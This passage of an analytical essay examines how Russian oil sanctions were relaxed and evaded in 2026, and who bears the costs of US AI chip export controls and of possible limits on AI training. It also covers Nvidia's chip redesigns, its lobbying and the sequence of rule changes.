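Governments can also sanction individual ships, and anyone who deals with a ship on the US list risks secondary sanctions. SupplyChainBrain's *Russian Tanker Sanctions Fail to Stop Ships Hauling Moscow's Oil* reports that the first ships sanctioned carried no cargo for six months. In April 2024 a few began to load Russian oil again, and by the end of July they had loaded five cargoes. They loaded six more in August, six in September and at least seven in the first ten days of October. Buyers apparently became more confident after the first deliveries went through without trouble.

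The United States added 183 vessels to its sanctions list at once in January 2025. *An update on the efficacy of sanctions against Russia* (Brooks and Harris, August 2025) found that a US listing was associated with a fall of about 80% in a tanker's activity, and that EU and UK listings had a much weaker effect.

Brookings' *The fading efficacy of US shadow fleet sanctions* (September 2026) covers the 134 ships that could be tracked out of the 216 on the US list. These ships carried about 35 million barrels a month in 2023 and 2024 and about 7 million in 2025, but the effect of the sanctions has since faded. Some of the renewed trade may be evasion, as in 2024, but some was legal under US rules because the United States temporarily allowed even listed ships to deliver Russian oil between March and June 2026.

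The EU has listed far more ships but stopped less of the trade. Ships on its list carried 48% of Russia's seaborne oil exports in June 2026, and 89% of the oil carried by the shadow fleet. Listing still costs Russia something, though. A shipbroker told S&P Global in late 2025 that unsanctioned tankers could charge 30% more for Russian cargoes, so some customers were evidently willing to pay to avoid a listed ship.

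Governments must also keep adding tankers to their sanctions lists, because a list that isn't updated gradually covers a smaller share of the fleet, even if no official decides to relax it. The shadow fleet was growing by about seven tankers a month, according to Harris in *The one problem with Russia's shadow fleet Europe still hasn't addressed*. The United States hadn't listed 635 of the 862 ships in KSE's count.

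### The relaxations of 2026

American sanctions on Russian oil seemed to be working fairly well just before the United States began to relax them. Trump had sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, in late 2025, and India had bought less Russian oil under American pressure. In February 2026, Russia's oil exports fell to their lowest volume since the invasion, and its monthly revenue from them fell from about $11 billion to $9.5 billion.

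At the end of that month, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Strait of Hormuz effectively closed, cutting off much of the Gulf's oil, and prices rose sharply.

| Date in 2026 | US decision | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | General License 133 | Russian oil already on ships, for delivery to India |
| 12 March | Wider 30-day waiver | Russian oil at sea, for any buyer, including on listed ships |
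| 17 April | General License 134B | Renewal until 16 May, after a lapse on 11 April |
| 17 June | Seaborne waivers lapse | None |
| 18 September | Trump signs the Graham Act | New tariffs and sanctions, due on 18 October |
| 9 October | General License 135 | Russian diesel, worldwide, until 7 April 2027 |
| 15 October | Extension of a Lukoil waiver | Certain dealings with Lukoil, until 2027 |
| 16 October | Waiver of the Graham Act | The new measures don't take effect |
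| October | Permission to sell sanctioned tankers | Buyers need US approval for each ship |

The March waiver also suspended the condition that Russian crude cost no more than $60 a barrel. Russia's income from all fossil fuel exports rose by 52% that month, to €713 million a day, according to CREA's *Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026). The waivers made the oil easier to sell, but the war would have raised its price anyway. Later in the year, Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries also increased crude exports, because Russia couldn't process as much oil at home.

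The Graham Act would have made the sanctions much tougher. It allowed duties of up to 500% on Russian goods, and a duty on the largest buyers' goods if they knowingly made new purchases on or after 18 October, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Trump Administration Waives Graham Act Sanctions And Tariffs Targeting Russia* (2026). Trump waived these measures two days before they were due to start. The waiver removed a threat that might have reduced purchases by China and India, but it wasn't erosion, because existing sanctions continued to stop as much trade as before.

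OFAC's *General License No. 135* (2026) relaxed sanctions, but no Russian diesel seems to have reached an American port under it. In 2022 Congress passed a separate ban on Russian oil imports, and Congressman Lloyd Doggett (2026), whose name is on that law, says the diesel deal violates it. In November New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, warned ports and businesses that they could face penalties for unloading the fuel. Three tankers went elsewhere, and at least some of the diesel went to Brazil, according to CBS News' *Russian diesel tankers blocked from New Jersey port*.

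The last of them left the American coast at the start of December. A lawyer quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Trump's diesel deal with Moscow falters* doubted that banks, ports or pipeline companies would take part while the 2022 ban remained in force. The ban shows how a law passed after a shock can keep a restriction in place when the president no longer wants it. Congress also passed the Graham Act, but included a power to waive it.

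The license made more difference in other countries. Turkey prepared to resume imports, and Novak said Russian diesel exports could reach 3.5 million tons a month by the end of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Sanctioned Tanker Bound for US Passes Through UK Waters*. That target looks ambitious because Bloomberg figures cited in RMF24's *Tankowce zawróciły, ale USA bronią umowy z Rosją* show that Ukrainian attacks have reduced Russia's diesel production by more than 35% since 2023.

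### Did voters' fuel prices move the president?

The 2026 relaxations might be an example of voters getting relief without organising, since fuel prices were high and the president's party faced midterm elections in November.

The spring waivers fit this account well. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States wouldn't renew its waivers for Russian or Iranian oil. Two days later, with high fuel costs putting pressure on households, the Treasury issued a new waiver for Russian oil, as The New Indian Express' *US extends waiver allowing sale of Russian oil already at sea* (2026) reports. The United States had also issued the Iranian waiver while at war with Iran. Concern about oil prices is a much more plausible reason for that decision than sympathy for the Iranian government.

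There was also some organised pressure. Bloomberg's *US Issues License to Allow Some Russian Oil Sales to India* (2026) reports that India's oil ministry had urged its diplomats to seek flexibility from Washington before the first waiver. That waiver applied only to India. A week later the United States opened the trade to every buyer, which India hadn't needed. India's request may explain why it got relief first, but the United States extended that relief to other buyers because of fuel prices.

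The October measures are harder to interpret. Trump announced the diesel deal less than a month before the midterms, when American diesel had cost more than $6 a gallon for weeks, and promised that it would quickly reduce pump prices. But the deal followed a call with President Vladimir Putin, and critics think Russia gained much more from it than American consumers did.

Miyares points out that the first tanker carried only enough diesel to supply the US for about two hours, and that all the promised fuel would last less than two weeks. The license also allows sales anywhere in the world until April 2027. Earlier licenses lasted about a month and covered only oil already at sea. It is unclear why Trump needed such a broad license if he only wanted to help American drivers before an election.

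Energy economists also doubted that prices would fall. Michael Lynch of the Energy Policy Research Foundation argued that any diesel sent to the United States would leave Russia's existing customers to buy elsewhere. His argument assumes that Russia exported no more than before, but Russia lifted a ban on fuel exports after the deal and may have added some supply. Even so, the deal covered only 4.8 million tons over six months, or about 200,000 barrels a day, less than 1% of the world's diesel consumption.

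Wright replied that the destination doesn't matter because diesel trades in a world market, and that American prices had fallen by a dollar a gallon since their September peak. But he also said Russian diesel was only a small part of the policy, so the fall in prices isn't good evidence that this deal worked. It's also unclear how much the plan to let investors buy sanctioned tankers and return them to legal trade would lower prices. An analyst quoted in FleetLeaks' *US Lifting Sanctions on "Dark Fleet" Vessels Won't Solve Tan* (2026) says many of those ships are already carrying oil, so the plan would mostly move capacity from one market to another.

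The critics make a good case that consumers gained little, but consumers could still have been the reason for the policy. A president worried about an election may want to announce something even if it barely affects prices. Concern about voters could also explain waiving the Graham Act, because threatening China and India with tariffs could have raised oil prices in the short term, as Miyares accepts. But Trump may have wanted better relations with Putin regardless of the price of diesel. Both motives favored the same decisions in October, so we can't tell from those decisions which mattered more.

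The spring waivers are therefore the better evidence for the voter account, and they make premise 3 less convincing during an oil shock. Voters are more diffuse than the 10,000 traders in the earlier example, yet they seem to have obtained relief within days. The relief required a president with the power to grant it, and voters had no control over its form. Russia and its customers could benefit from it whether or not it lowered fuel prices in New Jersey.

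### What the EU and Britain kept

The EU and Britain didn't follow the American waivers and kept their sanctions after the October diesel license. Britain added 12 tankers that month, bringing its list to more than 600 (Schuler, 2026, *UK Tightens Russian Oil Sanctions as U.S. Weighs Relief*). The British government says its sanctions now cover more than 90% of Russia's oil production capacity. That figure is the sanctioned companies' share of that capacity, and much of their oil still reaches customers.

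European rules did affect European companies. S&P Global reports that tankers operated by Greek companies loaded 379,000 barrels of Russian crude a day in March 2026, down from 551,000 in February. Oil prices were so high that Greek operators could hardly find a cargo under the EU's price cap, though the American waiver had made the trade easier for everyone else.

European governments find it much harder to stop foreign ships. In October a tanker on both the EU and UK sanctions lists loaded Russian diesel in the Baltic and sailed towards the Atlantic, probably through Britain's exclusive economic zone. Nobody intercepted it. The Maritime Executive suggests that the Royal Navy may have had no frigate available.

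## Which firms bear the cost of limits on AI compute

Premise 2 is that the costs of limiting AI compute fall on a few firms. Two countries buy most of Russia's oil, so the argument's contrast with oil holds only if the cost of chip controls is very concentrated. The concentration varies across parts of the chip industry, and limits on AI training would divide the cost differently from chip controls.

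### What the industry sells to China

Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design chips, manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan produce them, and toolmakers supply the manufacturers' machines. The main toolmakers include ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States. TSMC has over 90% of the market for making the most advanced chips, and only ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that this production relies on, according to *American Firm Response to U.S.-China Technological Competition* (Leung, 2023).

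*Collateral Damage*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that China bought 31.4% of the world's chips in 2022 and that American firms had 53.4% of that market. Their sales to China therefore made up about 17% of all chip sales, though most of these were ordinary chips that the controls don't cover.

The table gives China's approximate share of each company's revenue, based on the companies' annual reports. The first column of figures covers the last financial year that ended before the October 2022 rules, and the second covers the financial year closest to 2024.

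| Company | Role | Before the rules | Around 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designer | 26% | 13% |
| AMD | Designer | 25% | 24% |
| TSMC | Manufacturer | 10% | 11% |
| ASML | Toolmaker | 15% | 36% |
| Tokyo Electron | Toolmaker | 28% | 42% |
| Applied Materials | Toolmaker | 33% | 37% |
| Lam Research | Toolmaker | 31% | 42% |

The companies don't all define a Chinese sale the same way, so changes over time are more reliable than comparisons between companies. The toolmakers came to depend more on China after the rules. Chinese chipmakers could still buy machines for making older kinds of chips, and they had good reason to buy early in case the rules tightened. TSMC had lost much of its Chinese business before 2022, mostly because the United States cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2020.

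Even Nvidia sold more to China in 2024 than before the rules, about $17 billion compared with $7 billion. China's share of its revenue fell because sales elsewhere grew much faster. The serious losses came in 2025, when the ban on the H20 led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion, mainly for unsold stock and purchase commitments. That October, Jensen Huang said Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. The company expects revenue of $130 billion in the quarter ending in January 2027, and Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) quotes it as assuming no data-centre computing revenue from China.

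Huang has valued the Chinese market for AI chips at about $50 billion a year. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, and at that margin of about 56%, a tenth of the Chinese market would be worth $2.8 billion a year to it. In the earlier lobbying example, the $20 million campaign was worthwhile for any firm with more than $2 billion a year at stake, so Nvidia would have enough at stake to fund it alone. AMD estimated in 2025 that new restrictions would cost it about $1.5 billion in sales that year, which is below the threshold even before subtracting the cost of making the chips. On these numbers AMD could leave the lobbying to Nvidia, but it has lobbied too.

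So among the designers, the cost is about as concentrated as it could be. But $2.8 billion overstates Nvidia's loss if it can sell the same chips to other buyers. Its revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that it had plenty of them.

Other chip companies can lose sales when China retaliates against the controls. In May 2023 China said that Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a security review, and it banned some sales of Micron's products. According to CSIS's paper, the ban probably contributed to a 49% fall in the company's revenue that financial year. It can't have contributed much, because it came only about three months before the year ended and memory prices had already collapsed.

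### What restrictions cost American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provides the best evidence on the cost of export controls. It examines what happened to American companies when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put their Chinese customers on a restricted list. Companies need a licence to supply certain goods to foreign organisations on the strictest of these lists, the Entity List, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

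The share-price part of the study covers 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 American suppliers. For each event, the researchers compared the supplier's share price with the price predicted from general market movements, from 10 days before the announcement to 20 days after it. On average, the shares fell 2.5% below the prediction. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, which amounts to roughly $130 billion across all 156.

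The researchers also compared affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that sold to unlisted Chinese customers. They followed both groups from three years before a listing to three years after it. Affected suppliers stopped selling to listed customers, as BIS intended, but they also ended 50–75% more relationships with other Chinese customers and started 60–68% fewer new ones. The suppliers may have feared that these customers would pass goods on to listed firms or be listed next themselves. The suppliers didn't make up for the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

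*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), the earlier version of the study, puts the fall in revenue at 8.6% and in employment at 7.1%. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its average. Banks made fewer term loans to the affected suppliers and charged them higher interest margins, but didn't reduce their credit lines. The researchers found no robust effect on investment, so the suppliers seem to have responded to the loss by cutting staff rather than abandoning their long-term plans.

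The $130 billion estimate covers 12 years of listings in all industries, though CSIS's paper presents it as the market's response to the chip rules of 7 October 2022. Those rules restricted whole classes of chips and machines, so their cost could be larger or smaller. An index of the 30 largest American-listed chip companies fell 8% after the 2022 rules were announced and 3% after the update of October 2023, but recovered both times.

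The study's figures also suggest roughly who would pay to have a listing removed. The $857 million is the market's estimate of all the profit the average supplier will ever lose, so a campaign that raised the chance of relief by one percentage point would be worth only $8.6 million to that supplier, less than half of the $20 million cost in the example. It would be worth $1.3 billion to the 156 suppliers together. Some suppliers are large enough to pay for the campaign alone, although the average makes them look like a latent or intermediate group. A supplier that loses 2.5% of its value would do so if it was worth more than $80 billion, as a handful of technology companies were. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, likewise finds that firms that export controlled products vary widely in size.

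That paper also finds costs beyond the forbidden sales. After the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014, affected firms exported less of their other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more companies now have some reason to complain.

Some companies gain from controls. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that these firms' existing suppliers from third countries earned more. ASML sold more machines to China for several years, until the Dutch government gave in to American pressure and restricted those sales. Foreign competitors therefore have an interest in keeping controls in the United States and out of their own countries.

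CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* is more optimistic about chip companies. It compares research spending at 30 of them in the two years before and after October 2022. Spending rose by 68% at companies that had told investors the controls affected them, and by 27% at the others. This doesn't show that the controls were harmless, because the affected companies were mostly those selling to AI data centres, where demand was growing very fast, and they might have spent even more with Chinese sales as well. But it does make it hard to argue that the controls have left them short of money for research.

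CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to one of the New York Fed researchers, concedes that controls reduce sales but argues that American firms' standing relative to foreign competitors is what matters. On this view, the greater danger is that foreign suppliers will fill the gap and help China develop substitutes. A chip company could use the same argument to demand either that allies join the controls or that the controls be repealed.

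### Which chip companies worry most

Leung looked for divisions within the chip industry in 145 financial reports that 30 large American-listed chip companies filed in 2022 and 2023. He expected companies with their own factories to mind the conflict with China less, because the US government was subsidising domestic manufacturing. He calls this benefit a "security rent". Companies that only design chips, known as fabless companies, had no factories to expand, so they couldn't get the benefit that way.

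The fabless companies also had a larger share of their revenue at risk. They earned an average of 48.4% of it in China, compared with 26.3% for companies that both design and manufacture chips.

To measure the companies' attitudes, Leung used a technique that represents each word as a list of 300 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. He took the 12-word contexts in which the reports mentioned China and measured how close they were to words like "risk", "adverse" and "constraint". The contexts from companies with factories were consistently further from these words, and the difference was largest for companies that had announced new investment. They were more likely to mention lawsuits. Micron's reports, for example, described patent claims against it in Chinese courts.

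When Leung repeated the exercise for "export control", the difference largely disappeared. He suggests that both kinds of company worry about controls that go too far and differ mainly in how much they fear losing the Chinese market. The study therefore doesn't identify which companies oppose the controls. It measures tone in documents that companies write partly to avoid shareholder lawsuits, and a company can describe a risk gloomily without lobbying against it.

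Leung's lobbying figures show that what a company has at stake does not reliably predict its political activity. Qualcomm spent $7.1 million, Intel $5.9 million and AMD $5.4 million on lobbying that mentioned semiconductors or the CHIPS Act. Nvidia, already the most valuable of the 30 companies, disclosed only $90,000. The main benefit to be won at the time was subsidies for factories, and Nvidia had no factories. It was also offering Chinese customers the A800, a chip it could still sell them without a licence. Nvidia lobbied much more after the government restricted chips of that kind too.

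### From market value to political influence

In late 2025 Nvidia made up about 8% of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and the ten largest companies together made up about 40%. Most of those ten design AI chips, build AI models or rent out the computers that run them. Nvidia's quarterly profit has doubled since then, though its share price may not have risen as much.

A company's large share of the stock market might give it political influence in three ways. Pension funds hold the index, so a fall in a few companies' share prices reduces the savings of people who never chose to invest in AI. Households that feel poorer spend less, which can slow the economy. A president may also fear being blamed for a crash. The shareholders are a diffuse interest, much like the drivers who wanted cheaper fuel, and none of these effects requires them to organise.

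But a typical export control has little effect on the index. Nvidia makes up 8% of the index, so if its shares fell by 2.5%, like those of the average supplier in the New York Fed study, the index would fall by only 0.2%. Nvidia's shares would have to fall 12.5% to take 1% off the index. By contrast, limits on AI training could hurt many of the largest companies at once. If the shares of the top ten fell by a fifth, the index would lose 8%, which is enough for investors to notice.

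Voters also find it harder to trace a fall in their savings to a chip rule than to blame the government for fuel prices. The wealthiest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of household-owned shares, so the losses would fall mostly on people who could still pay their bills. The losses would also fall on political donors.

Falling markets sometimes change policy, but there is much less evidence that they have changed policy on chips. In April 2025 Trump suspended most of his new tariffs after shares had plunged and the government's borrowing costs had begun to rise. The Biden administration, however, kept its 2022 chip rules after chip shares fell, then tightened them a year later. Nvidia's shares dropped about 7% the day after it disclosed the H20 ban in April 2025, but fear of a crash can't easily explain why the government reversed the ban in July. By then the shares had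 reached a record high, and Nvidia had just become the first company in the world to be worth $4 trillion.

In November 2026 the government tightened the rules again, while Nvidia was in trouble for other reasons. According to Betz (2026), in *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy*, Huang resigned over personal conduct, returned after 11 days, and then had to answer questions in Congress about his resignation and export controls. A company whose influence depends heavily on one man's access to the president can lose that influence quickly, however large its market value.

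### Who would pay for limits on training

An international limit on AI training would affect the developers first, since they would have to stop or delay their most ambitious projects. But they would also save some of the money they now spend trying to overtake each other. Chip sellers would lose orders without a similar saving.

Most of the chips go to a small number of buyers. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the quarter to October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (2026). The rest went to specialised AI clouds, industry and other businesses. If, for illustration, training accounted for a third of the demand for these chips and a limit halved training demand, Nvidia would lose a sixth of its data-centre sales, or about $18 billion a quarter. By comparison, the whole Chinese market is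 worth $12.5 billion a quarter, at Huang's figure of $50 billion a year. Nvidia would lose less if developers used the chips no longer needed for training to serve customers with existing models.

Cloud companies are in a mixed position. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent computers to other AI developers and own stakes in some of them, and Google also develops its own models. A limit could leave the cloud companies with half-empty data centres. Some developers have also committed years in advance to paying for capacity. Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion in late 2025. A company with commitments that large may find it hard to support a limit for long, and its investors, who paid for rapid growth, might find it even harder.

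The heads of the main companies disagreed in public in September 2026.

| Company | Stated position |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first on its own. |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. |
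| SpaceX, owner of the developer xAI | Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own for safety and security reasons. |

Amodei set out his proposals in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported Altman's and Musk's replies, and ETV Bharat reported Zuckerberg's comments. Nvidia, which would lose sales under almost any limit, also wants to press ahead.

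The AI industry has put campaign money into both sides of the debate over regulation, with more of it going to the side against. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This spending has mostly concerned state laws and whether Congress should override them, so it isn't direct evidence of firms' views on training limits.

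### Would supporters of a limit keep it?

A developer can sincerely want a limit and still be tempted to break it. The table shows invented values of each outcome for a developer that supports a limit and for a company that sells chips to all developers.

| Outcome | Developer | Chip seller |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10 | 10 |
| Every developer keeps the limit | 12 | 6 |
| Only this developer keeps it | 3 | 9 |
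| Every developer except this one keeps it | 15 | 7 |

The developer would vote for the limit, because its payoff is 12 with the limit and 10 without it. Once the limit was in force, the developer would gain by secretly breaking it, which would raise its payoff from 12 to 15. If it came to believe that everyone else was cheating, it would want the limit abolished, since its payoff would be only 3 with the limit and 10 without it. The chip seller would want the limit abolished from the beginning.

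So this developer wouldn't press for a looser limit at first, and premise 2 overstates the political pressure against the limit by counting the developer's whole cost as pressure. The developer could still weaken the limit by evading it. Its support would also be fragile, because a rumour about one competitor might change its mind. French machine sales had a similar effect on Toshiba Machine, leading it to break CoCom's rules.

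Better verification would help, but developers have fewer ways to catch each other cheating than the cartel members in Stigler's theory, who can watch for lost customers. A developer that trains a forbidden model takes no customers from its rivals until it releases the model, which it might never do. Evaluators inside the companies could provide some of the missing information, which may be why Amodei and Altman began with them.

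A limit may also appeal more to companies that are ahead, because freezing the size of models would tend to preserve their lead. That might help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic are keener than Meta, though it doesn't explain Musk's support very well. The leaders could change their minds if another company overtook them shortly before the limit took effect.

### Resellers, data centres and renters

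Many smaller businesses gain from getting round the chip controls. A reseller that buys servers for $10 million and sells them in China for 30% more earns $3 million before shipping and other costs, far too little to fund a lobbying campaign. It wouldn't want to lobby against the controls anyway, because its mark-up would vanish if Nvidia could sell to China freely. The traders who supplied South Africa with oil were in a similar position.

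Nvidia, by contrast, usually gets paid when it sells a chip to the first buyer, wherever the chip ends up. Evasion therefore reduces what the controls cost Nvidia, and may weaken its incentive to investigate its customers. Legal and political risks strengthen that incentive. In November 2026, amid tighter restrictions, Nvidia's board created a committee to oversee national security and export compliance (Betz, *Nvidia adds board oversight of national security and export compliance*, 2026). The company's existing trade compliance team will report to the committee (Bonifacic, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*, 2026).

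Overseas data centres gain by renting computing power to Chinese companies that can't buy the chips themselves. Their owners would lose many of these customers if the United States lifted the controls, so they have reason to support a ban on sales to China as long as it doesn't cover rentals. Some owners are large enough to lobby alone. Their governments may also speak for them, as Jordan's did for its oil importers. The licence requirement of November 2026 gives Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries it names a reason to do so.

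The Chinese companies that rent the computers, which include some of the largest technology companies in the world, would benefit most from repeal. They can't expect much sympathy in Washington, but the Chinese government can bargain for them. In 2023, it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. China produced about 90% of the world's gallium and 60% of its germanium at the time.

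## How US chip controls were loosened, evaded and tightened

The US government mostly tightened its chip controls until May 2025, made its main relaxations between then and January 2026, and began tightening again in November 2026. The table lists the main steps. Evasion here includes legal ways around a rule that stayed in force.

| Date | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS requires licences for the fastest AI chips and for the machines that make them | Tightening |
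| From late 2022 | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which it has slowed down to escape the rule | Evasion (legal) |
| October 2023 | BIS changes its test so that it covers both chips | Tightening |
| 2024 | Nvidia sells China the H20, which passes the new test | Evasion (legal) |
| 2024 | Smugglers take restricted chips to China, perhaps 140,000 of them | Evasion |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts fast memory chips and adds about 140 organisations to the Entity List | Tightening |
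| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule | Tightening |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration bans the H20 | Tightening |
| May 2025 | The Commerce Department says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Non-enforcement |
| July 2025 | The administration reverses the H20 ban | Relaxation |
| September 2025 | BIS extends its blacklists to companies that listed firms own at least half of | Tightening |
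| November 2025 | BIS suspends that extension for a year | Relaxation |
| December 2025 | Congress drops the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill | None (a tightening fails) |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the H200 | Relaxation |
| 2024 to November 2026 | US authorities investigate Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, without blacklisting it | Possible non-enforcement |
| November 2026 | Commerce restricts overseas rental and shipments to more countries, and blacklists Megaspeed | Tightening |

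The AI Diffusion Rule is an unusually clear case of non-enforcement because Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world, with exemptions for close allies. Commerce made the announcement two days before companies had to start complying, and the rule stayed on the books for another 18 months without effect.

### Chips designed to escape the rules

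The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both of two thresholds. One was a processing score of 4,800, which is the number of trillions of operations the chip can do each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips, which matters when thousands of chips train a model together.

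Nvidia's A100 had a score of 4,992 and a link speed of 600, so it needed a licence. Nvidia then made the A800, with the same score but a link speed of 400, and could sell it to China without a licence.

BIS stopped using link speed as a test in October 2023, which brought the A800 under the controls. It also restricted some chips with scores between 2,400 and 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a score of 2,368. That was 15% of the score of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time, but the H20 could read data from its memory faster. This made it quite good at running finished models, but it was much worse at training new ones.

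Each redesign gave Nvidia about a year of sales before the government restricted the new chip too. The large firm in the earlier example lobbied to change a rule it couldn't risk breaking. Nvidia could also design a new product that complied with the rule, which a small reseller can't do.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

In early April 2025 Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club, and the press reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20. Despite Huang's access to the president, the government told Nvidia that same month that the chip needed a licence.

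Huang met Trump again in July, shortly before the reversal. But Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said H20 sales were part of an agreement under which China would supply rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. Lobbying and diplomacy favoured the same decision, as they had for ZTE in 2018, so it is hard to say how much Huang influenced it. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the chip sales to China that it had just allowed.

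Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, compared with about $4.6 billion in the quarter when the ban began. Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip, and officials had discouraged companies from buying it.

China won the November 2025 relaxation by retaliating. After BIS extended its blacklists to subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi then agreed that each side would suspend its new measures for a year. China's hold over rare earths is enough to explain the US concession, though American chip companies may have welcomed it.

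### The GAIN AI Act and the H200

In autumn 2025 the Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its version of the annual defence bill. The measure would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Its supporters said it would relieve shortages at home, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025).

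Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported the bill because it would have put them ahead of their Chinese rivals. Security hawks and AI safety advocates supported it too. Nvidia replied that the bill was unnecessary because the company wouldn't deprive American customers of chips. The White House also lobbied against the bill (TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*). On 3 December, while Huang was in Washington, news came that negotiators had left the measure out of the larger bill (Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025)).

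Microsoft and Amazon are each large enough to fund their own lobbying, so this was a contest between concentrated interests. Nvidia had more at stake than either, but it also had the president's support, which may have mattered more.

Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and TTNews describes it as better than any chip designed in China. The January 2026 rule set conditions, including independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China at half the volume shipped to American customers.

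The government collects its 25% as a tariff. According to CSIS's *Export Controls*, the chips travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the tariff applies, and then to China. They probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

### What lobbying did and didn't achieve

Nvidia's disclosed lobbying spending rose from $90,000 in 2022 to nearly $5 million in 2025, and the number of its lobbyists rose from four to 34, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. Nvidia made $5 million in profit about every ten minutes in the quarter to October 2026.

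Nvidia also lobbied through the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA). CBS News reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and an SIA board member, helped direct a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to preserve the industry's sales to China. The article doesn't say what period that figure covers. The SIA's own lobbying cost $1.8 million in 2025, so the total probably covers several years or includes spending by others. Even $10.5 million is only about half the cost of the hypothetical campaign in the earlier lobbying example.

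Olson expected the largest member of a group to pay for most of its lobbying while the others enjoyed the benefits. The SIA's smaller members may not have benefited in this way. A former official told CBS News that people grew frustrated with the association because it only echoed Nvidia, and that Nvidia wouldn't let it say it recognised the government's national security concerns. This is one unnamed person's account, and Nvidia says that Teter engages respectfully with others.

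Access to officials probably mattered more than the money. Two people familiar with Teter's contacts told CBS News that he sometimes called Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, several times a day. A former Commerce official said people in the department believed this had changed its priority from national security to Nvidia's success.

Teter testified to Congress on 2 December 2026 that, early that year, Commerce had shown Nvidia the conditions it planned to put on H200 sales. Nvidia asked two Chinese buyers, Alibaba and ByteDance, for comments, and at Kessler's request Teter explained their edits in a call with US agencies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* bases this account on a House committee's summary of the testimony, and notes that it is unclear whether Commerce accepted any of the edits.

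Nvidia also gave $25 million to Trump's White House ballroom project, five times what it spent on lobbying in 2025. The donation came a couple of months before the H200 decision, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*. Democrats in Congress want to investigate the connection. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the money bought the licence.

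Lobbying has had mixed results. Nvidia spent almost nothing on it in 2022, so the first rule is a poor test of whether it works. Nvidia later spent more and still faced new restrictions in December 2024 and April 2025. Its successes came after President Trump took office, with an AI adviser, David Sacks, who already thought that selling American chips abroad would strengthen American technology. Nvidia's lobbying increased at about the same time as the presidency changed, so their effects are hard to separate. Nvidia probably needed both, since the Biden administration had heard many of the same arguments and kept tightening the controls.

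### Would controls hand the market to Huawei?

Nvidia argues that controls give Huawei, its main Chinese rival, a protected home market, and that Huawei can use its sales there to produce on a larger scale, improve its chips and eventually set standards for the rest of the world. Huang repeated this argument to Congress in December 2026, according to *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* in The Business Times. Bapat and Kwon's model of sanctions also includes the risk of losing customers to a foreign competitor.

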